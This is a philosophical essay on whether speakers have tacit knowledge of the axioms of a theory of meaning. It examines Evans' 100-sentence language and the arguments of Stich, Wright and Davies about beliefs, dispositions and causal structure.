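Harman and Stich agree that the states exist and that inference probably connects them, but they disagree about which ones to call beliefs. Harman gives up the ordinary assumption that retinal stimulations are not beliefs, while Stich gives up the ordinary assumption that only beliefs figure in inference. Stich thought that there was also a factual question about whether the states people ordinarily call beliefs work differently from the others. If they do, anyone who follows Harman in extending the word "belief"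 will need a new word for the states that people used to call beliefs.

Harman's difficulties suggest that the boundary is real. If a retinal stimulation is a belief, we should be able to say what the person believes. Harman rejected the obvious answer, that their retina is being stimulated in a certain way, because most people know nothing about their retinas. He suggested instead that the stimulations represent something that may be impossible to put into words. Stich thought the content was easy to state. Saying that the person believes it sounds wrong because they are not aware of it and it hardly combines with anything else they believe.

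Stich's reply shows that we need the distinction, but not quite that "belief" is the right name for only one side of it. A reader who prefers to say that people have two different sorts of belief could accept everything Stich says about how the states work. Someone with an ordinary belief in *r* can argue about it, draw conclusions from it and change their mind when a colleague objects, while someone who merely stores *r* cannot, and this difference is what matters for predicting behaviour. Evans could make the same reply to anyone who proposed to call the axioms "beliefs" in some wider sense.

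### How Stich's test differs from Evans'

Stich and Evans both relied on inferential isolation, but Stich described it more cautiously. He said that subdoxastic states are "largely" isolated from beliefs. This allows stored grammar to help produce beliefs about sentences, which Evans' wording seems to rule out.

Evans and Stich disagreed about what else belief requires. Stich required awareness and Evans did not, but Stich had no condition about desire or action. He mentioned desires mainly to explain why a person might not answer a question truthfully.

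For ordinary people this second difference seldom matters. If a belief can lead to almost any other, it can lead to beliefs about how to get whatever the person wants, and so it can serve many projects. But the two tests give different results for an imaginary being that watches the sky, is aware of what it sees and reasons freely about it, but has no desires and never acts. When it sees dark clouds, it concludes that rain is coming. Its states pass Stich's test even though it never speaks, because he allowed that a person who cannot speak may still be conscious of a belief. But its states serve no projects, and if the being is incapable of wanting anything, they never could.

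It seems natural to say that this being believes rain is coming, which counts against treating Evans' test as a strict condition on belief. Evans could reply that the state *would* serve many projects if the being had desires. That may be fair, but it means imagining a very different kind of subject. If Evans is allowed to do that here, someone could ask him to do the same for the rat.

A state can also guide action flexibly and still fail Stich's test. Marley-Payne describes a baseball fielder who cannot say where a ball will land but runs to the right place to catch it. He could presumably use the same information to let the ball drop or to get out of its way. But if he believes that a ball landing beyond a certain line will set a record, he will not be able to conclude, as the ball leaves the bat, that it will set one. His information about the landing place is like the stored rule in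 this respect, though he can use it much more flexibly. A simpler explanation is that the fielder has no information about the landing place and just keeps adjusting his run to the ball's movement.

That explanation is less convincing for another of Marley-Payne's characters, a driver called Ben. Ben has heard that the bridge on his way to work is closed, and he tells anyone who asks that he will have to go round. But in the morning he sets off towards the bridge. He has brought his dry cleaning, and he passes the cleaner's only on this route. If he wants a bagel, he will change course to stop at the deli. He apparently has some state that combines with several of his desires to make him act as if the bridge were open. Yet if asked whether the bridge is open, he will say no, and even if he believes that an open bridge would mean the radio was wrong, he will not conclude that the radio was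 wrong.

Ben's state therefore partly meets Evans' condition about action, but it does not produce the new beliefs that Evans also required, and Ben has no conscious access to it. Marley-Payne concludes from cases like this that belief should be tied to intelligent action and not to what people say. One could instead hold that Ben believes the bridge is closed but was not thinking about it when he set off, much as Evans said of a person who absent-mindedly eats something they know to be poisonous. That would explain the wrong turn, but it explains the dry cleaning less well, because Ben seems to have packed it with the old route in mind.

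## Wright on why knowledge of sentence meanings passes and knowledge of axioms fails

Stich tested a state by asking which beliefs it can combine with. Wright put more weight on desire when he restated Evans' argument, and asked what a speaker could want that would change how they use an axiom. He wrote two texts on the subject in 1986. The shorter is the article in which he listed the three questions about how finite speakers understand new sentences. The longer, "Theories of Meaning and Speakers' Knowledge", appeared in his book *Realism, Meaning and Truth*.

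Wright wanted to know how philosophers, who run no experiments, could help explain what actual speakers can do. If speakers believed the axioms of a theory of meaning, philosophers could work out which beliefs would enable someone to understand every sentence of a language, and psychologists could find out which of those beliefs speakers have. According to Wright, Michael Dummett and John Campbell had both taken the idea that speakers know the axioms quite literally. Wright accepted Evans' argument even though it rules out this division of labor, but instead of appealing to dispositions, as Evans did, he preferred to compare speakers to a mechanism that embodies a program.

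### What a speaker can do with "Fa"

In Evans' language of 100 sentences, "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. Suppose a speaker, Ruth, knows this theorem. If she believes that John is bald and wants to describe him to someone who is meeting him at the station, she will say "Fa". If she believes that he has a full head of hair but wants to put off an admirer, she may lie by saying "Fa". When someone else says it, she may assent because she agrees or because she wants to please them. If John is in the room and is sensitive about his hair, she may say nothing.

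Wright gives lying, assent and silence as examples of how a person can express knowledge of what a sentence means. Ruth's silence can express this knowledge, even though people who don't know the language are silent too, because she would have spoken if John had left the room and they would not. She knows the same thing about "Fa" in every case, and what she does with that knowledge depends on her opinion of John's hair, who she is with and what she wants from them.

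In all these situations, the axiom that "a" refers to John only helps Ruth to understand the sentence. Wright allowed that the result varies, but it depends only on the other axioms:

- What Ruth takes "Fa" to mean depends on the states for "a" and "F" and on how the language combines names with predicates.
- What Ruth does about "Fa" depends on what she takes it to mean, on her other beliefs and on what she wants.

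A speaker's desires affect only what she does. Wright concluded that crediting her with implicit knowledge of the axiom means only that the beliefs she forms about sentences tend to fit it.

### Which desire?

Wright asked which desire explains why speakers use the axioms to form beliefs about sentences, and what they would do with the axioms if they had a different desire. He could answer neither question, and thought the case "worse than with the rat". He could at least describe a rat that uses its information in other ways, such as by putting the food in an experimenter's tea, but he could not describe a speaker who does the same with an axiom.

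The obvious candidate is a desire to understand, but Ruth does not seem to need one to understand "Fa". Suppose people at the next table are gossiping about John, and she would rather not know what they are saying. If she hears "Fa", she will understand it anyway. Covering her ears would only stop her from hearing the sentence. Nor can she use the axiom to misunderstand on purpose. If she pretends, as a joke, to take "Fa" to be about Harry, she must already have understood that it is about John. A person who knows that a food is poisonous will stop avoiding it and start eating it if they come to want to die, but no change in what Ruth wants seems to have a comparable effect on what she takes "Fa" to mean.

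However, the first of Wright's questions shows less than it seems to, because people often draw conclusions they have no wish to draw. Someone who believes that the last train leaves at six and that it is now seven will conclude that they have missed it, even if they would rather not. No desire explains this inference, yet its premises are plainly beliefs. If Ruth inferred her belief about "Fa" in the same way, we should not expect a desire to explain her inference either.

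The second question is therefore the important one. The belief that the last train leaves at six can lead someone to run for the station, or to lie about the timetable to a guest they want to keep. If knowledge of axioms had further uses like these, it would not matter that desire plays no part in ordinary understanding. Waights Hickman thinks it does, and that the way speakers choose their words gives straightforward answers to Wright's questions.

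### *Bleak House* and the two bishops

Campbell's remark about *Bleak House* suggests a defence of implicit knowledge. If a person can know the novel's plot even though that knowledge serves few projects, perhaps a speaker can know an axiom even though that knowledge is useful only for understanding sentences.

Wright dealt with the remark in a footnote about *explicit* knowledge. He pointed out that the uses of the plot vary with what a person believes and wants. He also said that a speaker who knows an axiom explicitly can lie about it, assent to it, keep silent about it or deny it sarcastically. For example, if Ruth can say that "a" refers to John, and a debt collector asks her whose name it is, she can answer that it is Harry's. So the stored axiom's subject matter is not the problem, since a speaker who knows the same information explicitly can use it for many purposes, just as a reader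 can use the plot of a novel.

That leaves knowledge that is both narrow and implicit. Weiss (2004), in *Knowledge of Meaning*, is sympathetic to the idea that speakers have implicit knowledge of what words mean, and that it is a genuine propositional attitude. Waights Hickman reports Weiss's comparison with chess. A player may know the best way to force checkmate with only two bishops and a king. We would expect this knowledge to show itself only in attempts to checkmate an opponent, because that is what it is for. While the knowledge is implicit, the player cannot even recite it to impress someone, because they cannot put it into words. On this view, we should not be surprised that implicit knowledge of word meanings shows itself only in the use of language.

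The comparison seems to help Wright at least as much. A player who wants to win will use the knowledge to force checkmate. A parent who wants a child to enjoy a longer game can use it to avoid checkmate, and a teacher can use it to stop one move short and ask the pupil to finish. The knowledge is limited to one activity, but its effect within that activity depends on what the player wants. Wright did not object to all implicit knowledge. In his longer essay he was willing to ascribe it to imaginary children who can play chess before they can talk. So saying that knowledge of language is naturally useful only for language is not enough to defend the view that speakers know the axioms. A defender must also show that speakers' desires affect how they use the axioms when they talk and listen.

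### Intentions and conventions instead of beliefs

Wright doubted that intentions could replace beliefs because he questioned whether anything in the use of words would count as a failed attempt to conform to an *axiom*.

We can explain some examples without knowledge of axioms, even though they seem at first to involve it. Suppose Ruth means to say that John is bald, says "Fb" by mistake and corrects herself to "Fa". Her intention to say that John is bald and her knowledge of what the two sentences mean explain both the slip and the correction. A separate intention to use "a" for John would add nothing. Or suppose she mistakes Harry for John across a crowded room, sees that he is bald and says "Fa". Her attempt to say something true about John is misguided only because she is wrong about who is in the room.

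A code name is a better example for the proposal. If Ruth and her friends agree to call John "a" so that he won't realise they mean him, each of them intends to use the name that way. They may forget and try again, or switch to another name if he becomes suspicious. But these intentions are explicit, and nobody learns a first language by making such agreements. The example shows what an intention about a name would be like, and so how little evidence ordinary speech provides for ascribing one.

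Conventions raise a further problem. In Lewis' account, people must expect others to keep to a convention and must also prefer to keep to it themselves if the others do. People can easily meet both conditions for whole sentences. Ruth expects other people to use "Fa" to say that John is bald, and she prefers to do the same because otherwise they would misunderstand her. She relies on the same expectation when she lies, because the lie will succeed only if the hearer takes the sentence in the usual way.

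For the axiom to be a convention, Ruth would also need a general expectation that people will use "a" for John. Wright worried that nothing would distinguish this expectation from a disposition to expect the right thing of each sentence. In Evans' language, ten separate expectations, one for each sentence that contains "a", would lead her to say and understand the same things as the general one. So an appeal to conventions runs into the same difference between sentences and their parts.

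### Whether axioms serve projects indirectly

One objection to the contrast is that an axiom may also serve many projects, through its theorems. The state for "a" helps to give Ruth her belief about "Fa", and she uses that belief when she lies, assents or stays silent.

If a state could pass the test by serving people's projects only indirectly, far too many states would pass. The states that record binocular disparity help people form beliefs about which objects are near, and people use those beliefs to catch things, avoid them or hide behind them. Activity in the optic nerve also helps people form such beliefs, but nobody would call that activity a belief.

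But Evans and Wright can't require a belief to affect action directly either, because ordinary beliefs often work through other beliefs. A cook who learns that the mushrooms in the soup are poisonous will conclude that the soup is dangerous and throw it away. Ordinary beliefs differ from the state for "a" in how varied these intermediate beliefs can be. Depending on what else the cook believes, they may also conclude that a guest needs a doctor, that the label on the jar is wrong or that the supplier is careless. The state for "a" leads only to beliefs about what sentences containing "a" mean.

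Ruth stores the 21 axioms of the compositional theory T2, while another speaker, Tom, stores the 100 axioms of the list T1. Both know what all 100 sentences mean. If they also share their other beliefs and desires, it seems that they will lie, assent and stay silent on the same occasions. Ruth's axioms affect what she does only by giving her beliefs about what the sentences mean, and Tom has those beliefs too. Ruth and Tom may differ in how they learned the language, or in what they would lose if they forgot a word, but those differences do not depend on what they want.

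If Waights Hickman is right that speakers also reason from the meanings of a sentence's parts, Ruth and Tom will sometimes act differently. Suppose a visitor takes "Fa" to mean that Harry is bald. Ruth can tell at once that the visitor is wrong about "a", and can start teaching them the name. Tom can tell that they have misunderstood the sentence, but he has stored nothing about "a" on its own and would have to work it out by comparing the ten sentences that contain it. The indirect-service objection fails if axioms affect reasoning only through theorems, but in cases like this axioms may affect reasoning directly.

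### Whether speakers can know the theorems without knowing the axioms

The contrast also requires that speakers know the theorems, which may seem hard to reconcile with the claim that they do not know the axioms. A person normally gains knowledge by inference only if they know the premises. If Ruth infers the meaning of "Fa" from axioms she does not believe, it is unclear how she can know what the sentence means.

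Ruth may not infer what "Fa" means. Pettit (2010), in *On the Epistemology and Psychology of Speech Comprehension*, contrasts two views of how people know what others say. On the first, perhaps the more natural, they infer it from what they hear, using their competence in the language's syntax and semantics. On the perceptual view, native speakers can perceive what someone says without inferring it. If the perceptual view is right, Ruth can know what "Fa" means without knowing the axioms, just as someone can know that a pig is nearby without knowing anything about their retinas. Wright would then have an answer to the worry about premises.

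But the perceptual view might make knowledge of the theorems unnecessary too. If Ruth simply hears someone say that John is bald, she may not need a belief about the sentence "Fa". Waights Hickman quotes the philosopher Jennifer Hornsby as suggesting that we do have knowledge of meaning but ordinarily don't use it. If so, Ruth knows the theorem but does not rely on it in ordinary conversation.

Gross (2010), in *Knowledge of Meaning, Conscious and Unconscious*, gives an example suggesting that speakers do rely on knowledge of what their sentences mean. A German speaker tells a friend, in German, that there are apples in the fridge, so that the friend can find a snack. A learner overhears this, thinks she said something about apes, and asks why she put it that way. She replies that "Äpfel" means apples, and that her sentence means that there are apples in the fridge. Gross accepts that people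 can invent reasons after the fact, but thinks we should believe her unless we have evidence that she did. She would have had the same reason for her choice of words if the learner had not been there, and so would a German speaker who knew no English.

This is good evidence for Wright's claim about sentences, but the speaker explains what a word means as easily as what the sentence means. If her answer shows that she relied on a theorem, it seems to show that she also relied on something very like an axiom. The only thing an ordinary speaker could not explain is how German combines words into sentences. That suggests a line between words and rules of combination rather than between axioms and theorems. Wright could reply that her explicit belief about "Äpfel" is separate from the state that helps her understand sentences, but he would then have to say why her belief about the whole sentence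 is not separate too.

Evans' simple language also hides a difference between theorems and what speakers know. Ruth can easily have the belief that "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. Theories of English often produce more technical results. In one standard theory that Gross discusses, "Every person ponders" is true if and only if |*P* − *Q*| = 0, where *P* is the set of persons, *Q* is the set of things that ponder, and |*P* − *Q*| is the number of things in *P* that are not in *Q*. Ordinary speakers know that the sentence means that every person ponders, though they may have no idea what a set is. To get from the theorem to what they know, one needs some set theory:

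1. |*P* − *Q*| = 0 if and only if *P* is a subset of *Q*.
2. *P* is a subset of *Q* if and only if every member of *P* is a member of *Q*.
3. Something is a member of *P* if and only if it is a person, and a member of *Q* if and only if it ponders.
4. So |*P* − *Q*| = 0 if and only if everything that is a person ponders. (From 1, 2 and 3.)

Perhaps speakers' minds carry out these steps unconsciously. But other kinds of sentence would need other steps, and Gross points out that evidence for the theory of meaning is not yet evidence for any of them. Or perhaps the theorem and the speaker's belief state the same content in two ways, so no further steps are needed. Even then, the two might be separate states. Someone who takes courses from linguists with rival theories may repeatedly change their mind about the right analysis of a sentence, but they will go on using it as before.

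For English, then, many theorems seem to belong with the axioms, since speakers cannot state them or offer them as reasons. Wright's contrast still makes sense if we draw it between what speakers take sentences to mean and all the information their minds use to work that out. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* says that a speaker's tacit knowledge of a theory of meaning "isn't any form of knowledge", because it has no connection to reasons, justification or concepts. Evans could largely agree, since he used "tacit knowledge" only for a set of dispositions.

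## If not beliefs, then dispositions, causal structures or a program

Evans proposed that tacit knowledge of an axiom is a disposition, a tendency to do a certain thing in certain circumstances. On his proposal, a speaker who tacitly knows T2, the compositional theory with 21 axioms, has a separate disposition for each word to form correct beliefs about the sentences that contain it. The speaker's desires play no part in this, so the proposal fits Evans' conclusion that the states behind language use are not beliefs.

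### Evans' definitions

Evans defined tacit knowledge separately for names and predicates. To state the definitions briefly, let K mean "the speaker tacitly knows that", H "the speaker hears" and J "the speaker judges that". A speaker tacitly knows that "a" refers to John if and only if they have a disposition such that:

> (ΠΦ)(ΠΨ) [(K(an object satisfies Φ ↔ it is Ψ) & H(Φa)) → J(Φa is true ↔ John is Ψ)]

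A speaker tacitly knows that an object satisfies "F" if and only if it is bald, if and only if they have a disposition such that:

> (Πα)(Πx) [(K(α refers to x) & H(Fα)) → J(Fα is true ↔ x is bald)]

The double arrow means "if and only if". The symbol Π works like "for every", but it ranges over expressions. Any predicate of the language can replace Φ, and any name in it can replace α. English predicates such as "happy" replace Ψ, and English names such as "Harry" replace *x*.

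Ruth tacitly knows that "a" refers to John if, whenever she hears "a" with a predicate whose condition she tacitly knows, she tends to judge that the sentence is true if and only if John meets that condition. She tacitly knows that the condition for "F" is being bald if, whenever she hears "F" with a name whose bearer she tacitly knows, she tends to judge that the sentence is true if and only if that bearer is bald. When she hears "Fa", both dispositions lead her to judge that it is true if and only if John is bald.

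So far, the definitions give no reason to prefer T2 to T1, the list of 100 axioms. Tom, who stores the list, makes the same judgements as Ruth about all 100 sentences. If a disposition were only a pattern in what people do, he would have the same dispositions as her.

Evans therefore used "disposition" in what he called a full-blooded sense, to mean an underlying state that causes the pattern. In a passage Wright quotes, Evans requires a speaker to have 20 such states for T2, one for each name and predicate. Two of them help explain the speaker's reaction to any given sentence, and each helps explain the reactions to ten sentences. T1 would require 100 states, each responsible for a single sentence.

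### What learning and forgetting would show

These two arrangements would produce different patterns when a speaker learns or forgets part of the language.

| What happens | Ruth, who has 20 states | Tom, who has 100 states |
|---|---|---|
| One state fails | She loses 10 sentences | He loses 1 sentence |
| Two states fail (for Ruth, those for "a" and "F") | She loses 19 sentences | He loses 2 sentences |
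| As a beginner, the speaker learns only the 19 sentences that contain "a" or "F" | She can understand all 100 | He can understand 19 |
| The speaker learns "Fk", where "k" is a new name | She gains 10 sentences | He gains 1 sentence |

Ten sentences contain "a" and ten contain "F", which makes 19 in total because "Fa" is in both groups. Those 19 sentences include every name and every predicate at least once, so Ruth has all she needs for the other 81, while Tom would need 81 more lessons.

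Suppose that after an injury a speaker no longer understands ten sentences, all of which contain "a". We would expect this if Ruth had lost one state. If Tom were equally likely to lose any ten of the 100 sentences, the chance that all ten would share a name would be about one in 1.7 trillion, because only ten of the roughly 17 trillion possible sets do. But injuries do not damage the brain at random, and one injury could easily remove all ten sentences with "a" if Tom's brain kept them close together.

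Johnson and Lepore, in *Knowledge and Semantic Competence*, report that Evans also hoped for evidence from how speakers perceive the structure of sentences. He thought the best evidence would be an account of comprehension in terms of the brain, from which "we can simply see" which theory is right. Wright disagreed. He thought neuroscientists could not overrule the evidence about what people learn and forget together, because they would need it to decide whether two patches of activity were one state or two.

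Johnson and Lepore distinguish two challenges that a reader might find in Quine's paper on rival grammars. One is how there *could* be evidence for one of two equivalent theories, and the other is whether there *is* any. The first is easy to answer. Perhaps there is a possible world in which people under hypnosis write down the grammar they use, though that would not show which grammar actual people use. Evans' patterns of learning and loss answer the first challenge much better than hypnosis does, because researchers could look for them in real speakers. They do not answer the second, since nobody speaks Evans' language of 100 sentences.

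### The axiom with no work to do

T2 has 21 axioms, but Evans required only 20 states, and Wright based an objection on this difference. The extra axiom is the rule of combination, which joins names to predicates. Without it, nobody could derive the meaning of any sentence from T2. Yet a speaker with Evans' 20 dispositions understands all 100 sentences, because each disposition is defined by what the speaker does on hearing a name and a predicate together. So if the axioms of T2 only describe those dispositions, there is no disposition for the rule of combination to describe.

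The gap arose because Evans had asked for a disposition for each *expression* with its own axiom, and the rule of combination is not about any one expression. Wright could think of no plausible change to the definitions that would give the rule its own disposition, and he concluded that Evans had not explained what it means for T2 to be true of a speaker.

Davies' defence of Evans involves a third theory, T3, which *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* describes. T3 keeps the ten axioms for names but builds the rule of combination into each axiom for a predicate. The meaning of "Fa" then takes four steps to reach, where T2 needs six:

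1. "a" refers to John. (Axiom for the name "a".)
2. A sentence that couples "F" with a name is true if and only if the object to which the name refers is bald. (Axiom for the predicate "F".)
3. "Fa" is true if and only if the object to which "a" refers is bald. (From 2.)
4. "Fa" is true if and only if John is bald. (From 1 and 3.)

T3 has 20 axioms, the same as the number of states Evans required, so his definitions match T3 better than they match T2, the theory he chose. Wright's objection therefore seems right about T2, but it is a much weaker objection to the idea that speakers have states that match the axioms of a compositional theory.

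T2 is true of a speaker only if the speaker has a 21st state that helps them understand all 100 sentences. The two theories differ by only about 5 per cent in their number of axioms, and they are harder to tell from each other than from T1. A speaker who lost the 21st state would lose every sentence at once, but so would someone who lost all ten predicates or simply became very confused.

Davies looked instead at how speakers revise what they know. Suppose people begin to use these sentences to talk about the past, so that "Fa" now means that John used to be bald. If Ruth has a state for the rule of combination, she might change it after a few examples and then take "Gb" to mean that Harry used to be happy, though she has heard neither "G" nor "b" used in the new way. If she has only the states that match T3, the rule is spread over ten of them, and she would have to change them one predicate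 at a time. A change that spread to every sentence would be good evidence for T2, but one that spread only to sentences with "F" would be weaker evidence for T3, because someone with a state for the rule might decide that only the word "F" had changed.

### The circle in the definitions

Wright also objected that the definitions are circular. The definition for "a" mentions what the speaker tacitly knows about predicates, and the definition for "F" mentions what the speaker tacitly knows about names, so understanding either one requires already understanding the other.

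Wright considered two excuses for the circularity. The first is that it may only reflect what we ordinarily mean by understanding a word, since to understand a name is to be able to understand sentences that contain it, provided one understands the rest of the sentence. The second is that a circular account can still be informative if it is not meant to introduce the idea to someone who lacks it. He thought both points fair, but held that a description of a disposition should specify both what the thing is disposed to do and when it will do it. Ductility, for example, is a metal's capacity to stretch into wire. Nobody would be satisfied with an account of it that described how a metal behaves when it has some further property, and then described that property only by how ductile metals behave.

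The circle seems harmless because we can define all the states at once. A speaker tacitly knows the axioms for the words if and only if the speaker has 20 states, one for each word, such that the state for any name and the state for any predicate together cause the right judgement about the sentence made from them. This defines "tacitly knows" without using the phrase in the definition, but it depends entirely on causes, so it needs an account of which causes matter.

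### Two readers of 125 letter strings

Davies' causal-structure account is meant to provide this. One of his examples is about reading aloud, where meaning plays no part. The strings to be read have three letters, with five possible letters in each position, so there are 5 × 5 × 5 = 125 strings. One reader pronounces them using 5 + 5 + 5 = 15 rules, each of which assigns a sound to a letter in a certain position. Another produces exactly the same sounds using a list of all 125 strings with their pronunciations.

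Both readers conform to all 15 rules, in the sense that a linguist could use the rules to predict every sound they make. Twenty-five of the strings begin with the same letter. In the first reader, the same state produces the opening sound of all 25, but in the second, each opening sound has a separate cause, and their likeness is only a fact about the list.

Davies would credit the first reader, but not the second, with tacit knowledge of the rules. On his view, someone tacitly knows a rule when all the transitions that fit the rule have a common cause inside that person. The rule need not be written down anywhere, in the brain or outside it. Budding (2025), in *What Do Large Language Models Know?*, describes tacit knowledge in this sense as more than conformity to a rule but less than explicit knowledge of it.

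The account applies to theories of meaning in the same way. In T2 and T3, the derivations for the ten sentences that contain "a" all use the axiom that "a" refers to John. If one state in Ruth helps to cause her understanding of all ten, the causes of her understanding match the pattern of the derivations. Davies called this required match the *mirror constraint*. T1 fails it as an account of Ruth because its axioms for "Fa" and "Ga" are unrelated, while her understanding of the two sentences has a common cause. The same constraint makes T1 the right theory for Tom.

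The circle also disappears, because we can identify the common cause of the ten judgements by its effects on them, whatever we say about tacit knowledge of predicates. But the account then depends entirely on the idea of a common cause, and Davies himself gave a case in which common causes are misleading.

### A memory that needs feeding

In Davies' case, a speaker called C has T1 in an internal code. C stores the meanings of the 100 sentences in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, one sentence per cell. Each cell needs two kinds of nutrient to keep its contents. We can picture one flowing along the rows, through a separate pipe for each name, and the other down the columns, through a separate pipe for each predicate.

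If the pipe for "a" becomes blocked, the ten cells for sentences with "a" go blank. If the pipe for "F" fails as well, C loses 19 sentences in total, exactly as Ruth would. Although C has stored a list, it even seems to meet the numerical part of Evans' requirement, since it has 20 pipes, each sentence depends on two of them, and each pipe serves ten sentences.

One could reply that the pipes only keep the memory working, as oxygen keeps a brain working, and so do not explain what C takes a sentence to mean. Davies' diagnosis was similar. He suggested that the pipes are not sensitive to the information in the cells, since the same two pipes would feed the cell for "Fa" in the same way if it held the information that Harry is tall. Ruth's state for "a", by contrast, determines that the ten sentences are about John rather than someone else.

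The difference between Ruth and C shows when they are corrected. If Ruth discovers that other people use "a" for Henry and changes the state that stores its reference, her interpretation of all ten sentences will change together, and she will take "Ga", for example, to mean that Henry is happy. If C learns that "Fa" means that Henry is bald, only the cell for "Fa" will change. The other nine cells will still be about John, even if the pipes are working well.

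Evidence about learning would also show that T2 is false of C, at least if we could watch C start from nothing. Once C has learned 19 sentences, the other 81 cells will be empty, and no amount of nutrient will fill them. So the case shows that loss alone is poor evidence for T2, even when the pattern of loss matches T2 perfectly, but it does not show that all of Evans' evidence is unreliable.

The blog post raises the objection that someone might invent a similar case for revision. Perhaps a device in C's memory detects when the cell for "Fa" changes and alters the other cells in the same row. If the device copied the new contents across, C would take all ten sentences to mean that Henry is bald. The device would instead have to replace John with Henry and leave the ten conditions unchanged. To do this, it would have to treat what "a" contributes to a sentence separately from what "F" contributes,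 and it would then hold something very like the information in Ruth's state.

Even so, C would not be quite like Ruth. The device would operate only when C revised a sentence. When C heard "Ga" in ordinary conversation, only the cell for "Ga" would operate. Perhaps we should say that C has tacit knowledge of the reference of "a" for revising sentences but not for understanding them. This result is strange but not absurd, and it suggests that Davies still needed an account of when a state carries information and when it merely has convenient effects. The blog post expresses doubt that he could provide one.

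C might also revise all ten sentences by reasoning. After learning that "Fa" is about Henry, C could easily guess that "a" refers to Henry elsewhere and correct the other nine sentences one by one. That would show that C has an ordinary belief about the name, but it wouldn't show how C stores the language. Revision is evidence about the stored state only if the change spreads without this sort of reasoning.

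If it spreads because a friend has told Ruth that "a" refers to Henry, then her stored state has responded to something she believes, which may be a difficulty for Evans. He could accept this, because he denied only that the state combines with beliefs to produce *further beliefs*. But the state would then be less isolated than the states in Stich's example, which register binocular disparity and which probably no belief could produce.

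### A list with causal facts added

Wright's most searching objection was that Evans' evidence gives no reason to prefer T2 to a longer version of T1. Suppose we add 20 claims about causes to the 100 statements of meaning in T1. One might be that a single brain state helps explain the speaker's competence with every sentence that contains "a". The resulting 120 statements would describe both what Ruth judges about each sentence and the pattern of what she learns and forgets. None of the 20 added claims mentions reference, truth or anything else to do with meaning. Wright asked why, if the task is to describe the causes of a speaker's judgements, we should use axioms about meaning.

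The objection would suit the more modest theorist Johnson and Lepore describe, who states what speakers are disposed to judge about sentences and leaves the mechanisms to neuroscience. For that theorist, T1 and T2 are equally good. Evans wanted more, because he thought T2 could be the right account of a speaker and T1 the wrong one.

Everything in Wright's longer list could be true of C, since the working pipe for "a" is a single state on which C's competence with all ten sentences depends. But Ruth and C differ in what they would do if they discovered that "a" refers to Henry. To predict this difference, we have to add that Ruth's state carries the information that "a" refers to John, and the description then includes the axiom again.

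The same point applies to new names. If Ruth learns that "Fk" means that Mary is bald, the claim that one state will lie behind all her judgements about sentences with "k" does not yet imply what she will take "Gk" to mean. But if "k" now refers to Mary for her, and "G" means happy, it follows that she will take "Gk" to mean that Mary is happy.

Wright could reply that we can describe the effects of these states without the word "refers". We might say that the state for "k" leads Ruth to form beliefs about Mary, including the belief that Mary is happy when the state for "G" is also active. This reply is fair, but it seems to leave little to argue about. The description assigns the same person to "k" as the axiom does, and we derive judgements about new sentences from it in the same way, so it is hard to see what we gain by denying that it is about meaning.

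Miller replied more directly. According to the blog post, he held that a theory counts as a theory of meaning if the conditions it has to meet guarantee that it yields the meanings of sentences, whatever its own statements are about. Davidson's theories are a precedent, since their theorems are about truth but we are supposed to learn about meaning from them. This answers the complaint that the theory lacks the right subject matter. It does not by itself show that an axiom about "a" is better than a list with causal claims attached, because the list also yields the right meanings. Showing that the axiom is better requires the sort of difference that separates Ruth from C.

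### The pigeon and the program

Wright also objected that Evans' view did not fit how philosophers work. If Evans was right, nobody could decide which words and constructions need axioms without first studying what learners pick up together and what patients lose together. Philosophers had not done this, but relied on what competent speakers can say about meanings. They sorted expressions into categories much like those of the logician Gottlob Frege, even where English sentences look quite different. Wright admitted that philosophers might just have overlooked the right account of their own project, but he preferred an account on which it made sense to work without such studies.

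Wright used the homing pigeon as a model. A pigeon released in a strange place far from home can find its way back, which people could not do without charts and instruments. To explain how it does this, Wright suggested, we would first look for a theory that a device could use to do the same. The theory would yield a theorem about what to fly towards from a description of what the bird can sense around it. A new description from further along the route would yield another theorem, and so on until the bird was home.

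Nobody is tempted to say that the pigeon believes such a theory. If anyone were, the many-projects test would count against it, since the information would serve only to get the bird home. The aim is to understand the bird as a sophisticated mechanism, and Wright divided the work into stages:

1. Write a program that would turn the information available to the bird into successful directions.
2. Work out how a physically possible device could run the program.
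3. Find out how actual pigeons embody such a device.

Only the last stage requires research on pigeons. A theory of meaning would be the program for a speaker. Given a description of a sentence, the theory yields a theorem about what the sentence means, and philosophers can try to write it without doing empirical research.

Wright thought the comparison also explains why the theory must have finitely many axioms. We have no idea how to build a computer that contains infinitely many pieces of information that don't all follow from some finite set. Saying that evolution managed it would only restate the problem of how finite speakers understand endlessly many sentences.

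Wright himself pointed out some differences between the pigeon and a speaker. We do not know which cues a pigeon responds to, whereas we can take it that speakers respond to the words they hear or see. And nothing in the pigeon's case corresponds to understanding a sentence through its parts. The speaker's mechanism also produces beliefs, a difference he did not stress. Johnson and Lepore describe an argument of Lepore's that mechanisms of this sort can cause beliefs about what people say but cannot give the hearer *reasons* for them. Ruth might come to believe that, according to her friend, John is bald, and be "clueless" about why she believes it. She could answer that her friend said "Fa", and that "Fa" means that John is bald. But if only a program produced her belief about "Fa", she has no reason to offer for that belief.

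Jerry Fodor argued in 1968 that the same kind of case does reveal tacit knowledge. He held that if a machine gives the best possible simulation of an organism's behaviour by following certain instructions, we may infer from the similar effects that the causes are similar, and that the organism tacitly knows the instructions. Wright's pigeon is a counterexample if "knows" has anything like its usual meaning. Johnson and Lepore raise a further problem with the inference. Infinitely many programs could have produced the finitely many things an organism has done, so we need to know what makes one simulation better than another before we can infer anything from the best one.

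Wright faces the same difficulty at his third stage. T1, T2 and T3 are all programs that would enable a machine to interpret the 100 sentences. To claim that Ruth embodies T2 and Tom embodies T1, we have to say how Ruth and Tom differ. Their judgements about sentences are the same, so the difference must lie in how those judgements come about. On Davies' account, Ruth's judgements come from states that play the same part in her understanding as the axioms of T2 play in its derivations.

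Miller argued in *Tacit Knowledge* that Wright's proposal presupposes Evans and Davies's account rather than replacing it. The choice between programs makes this very plausible. Wright had said it was urgent to clarify what it is for a system to "embody" information, and the mirror constraint is at least a first attempt to do so.

Wright saw no reason why each axiom should correspond to a single brain state, or why each such state should be the basis of a separate disposition. In a computer, one instruction may depend on many parts of the hardware, and one part may serve many instructions. This seems a good objection to Evans, who required exactly one state for each word. It is a weaker objection to Davies, who can allow the common cause to be spread over any amount of the brain, provided that changing what it stores about "a" would change how Ruth understands all ten sentences.

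## The case that knowledge of word meanings passes the test

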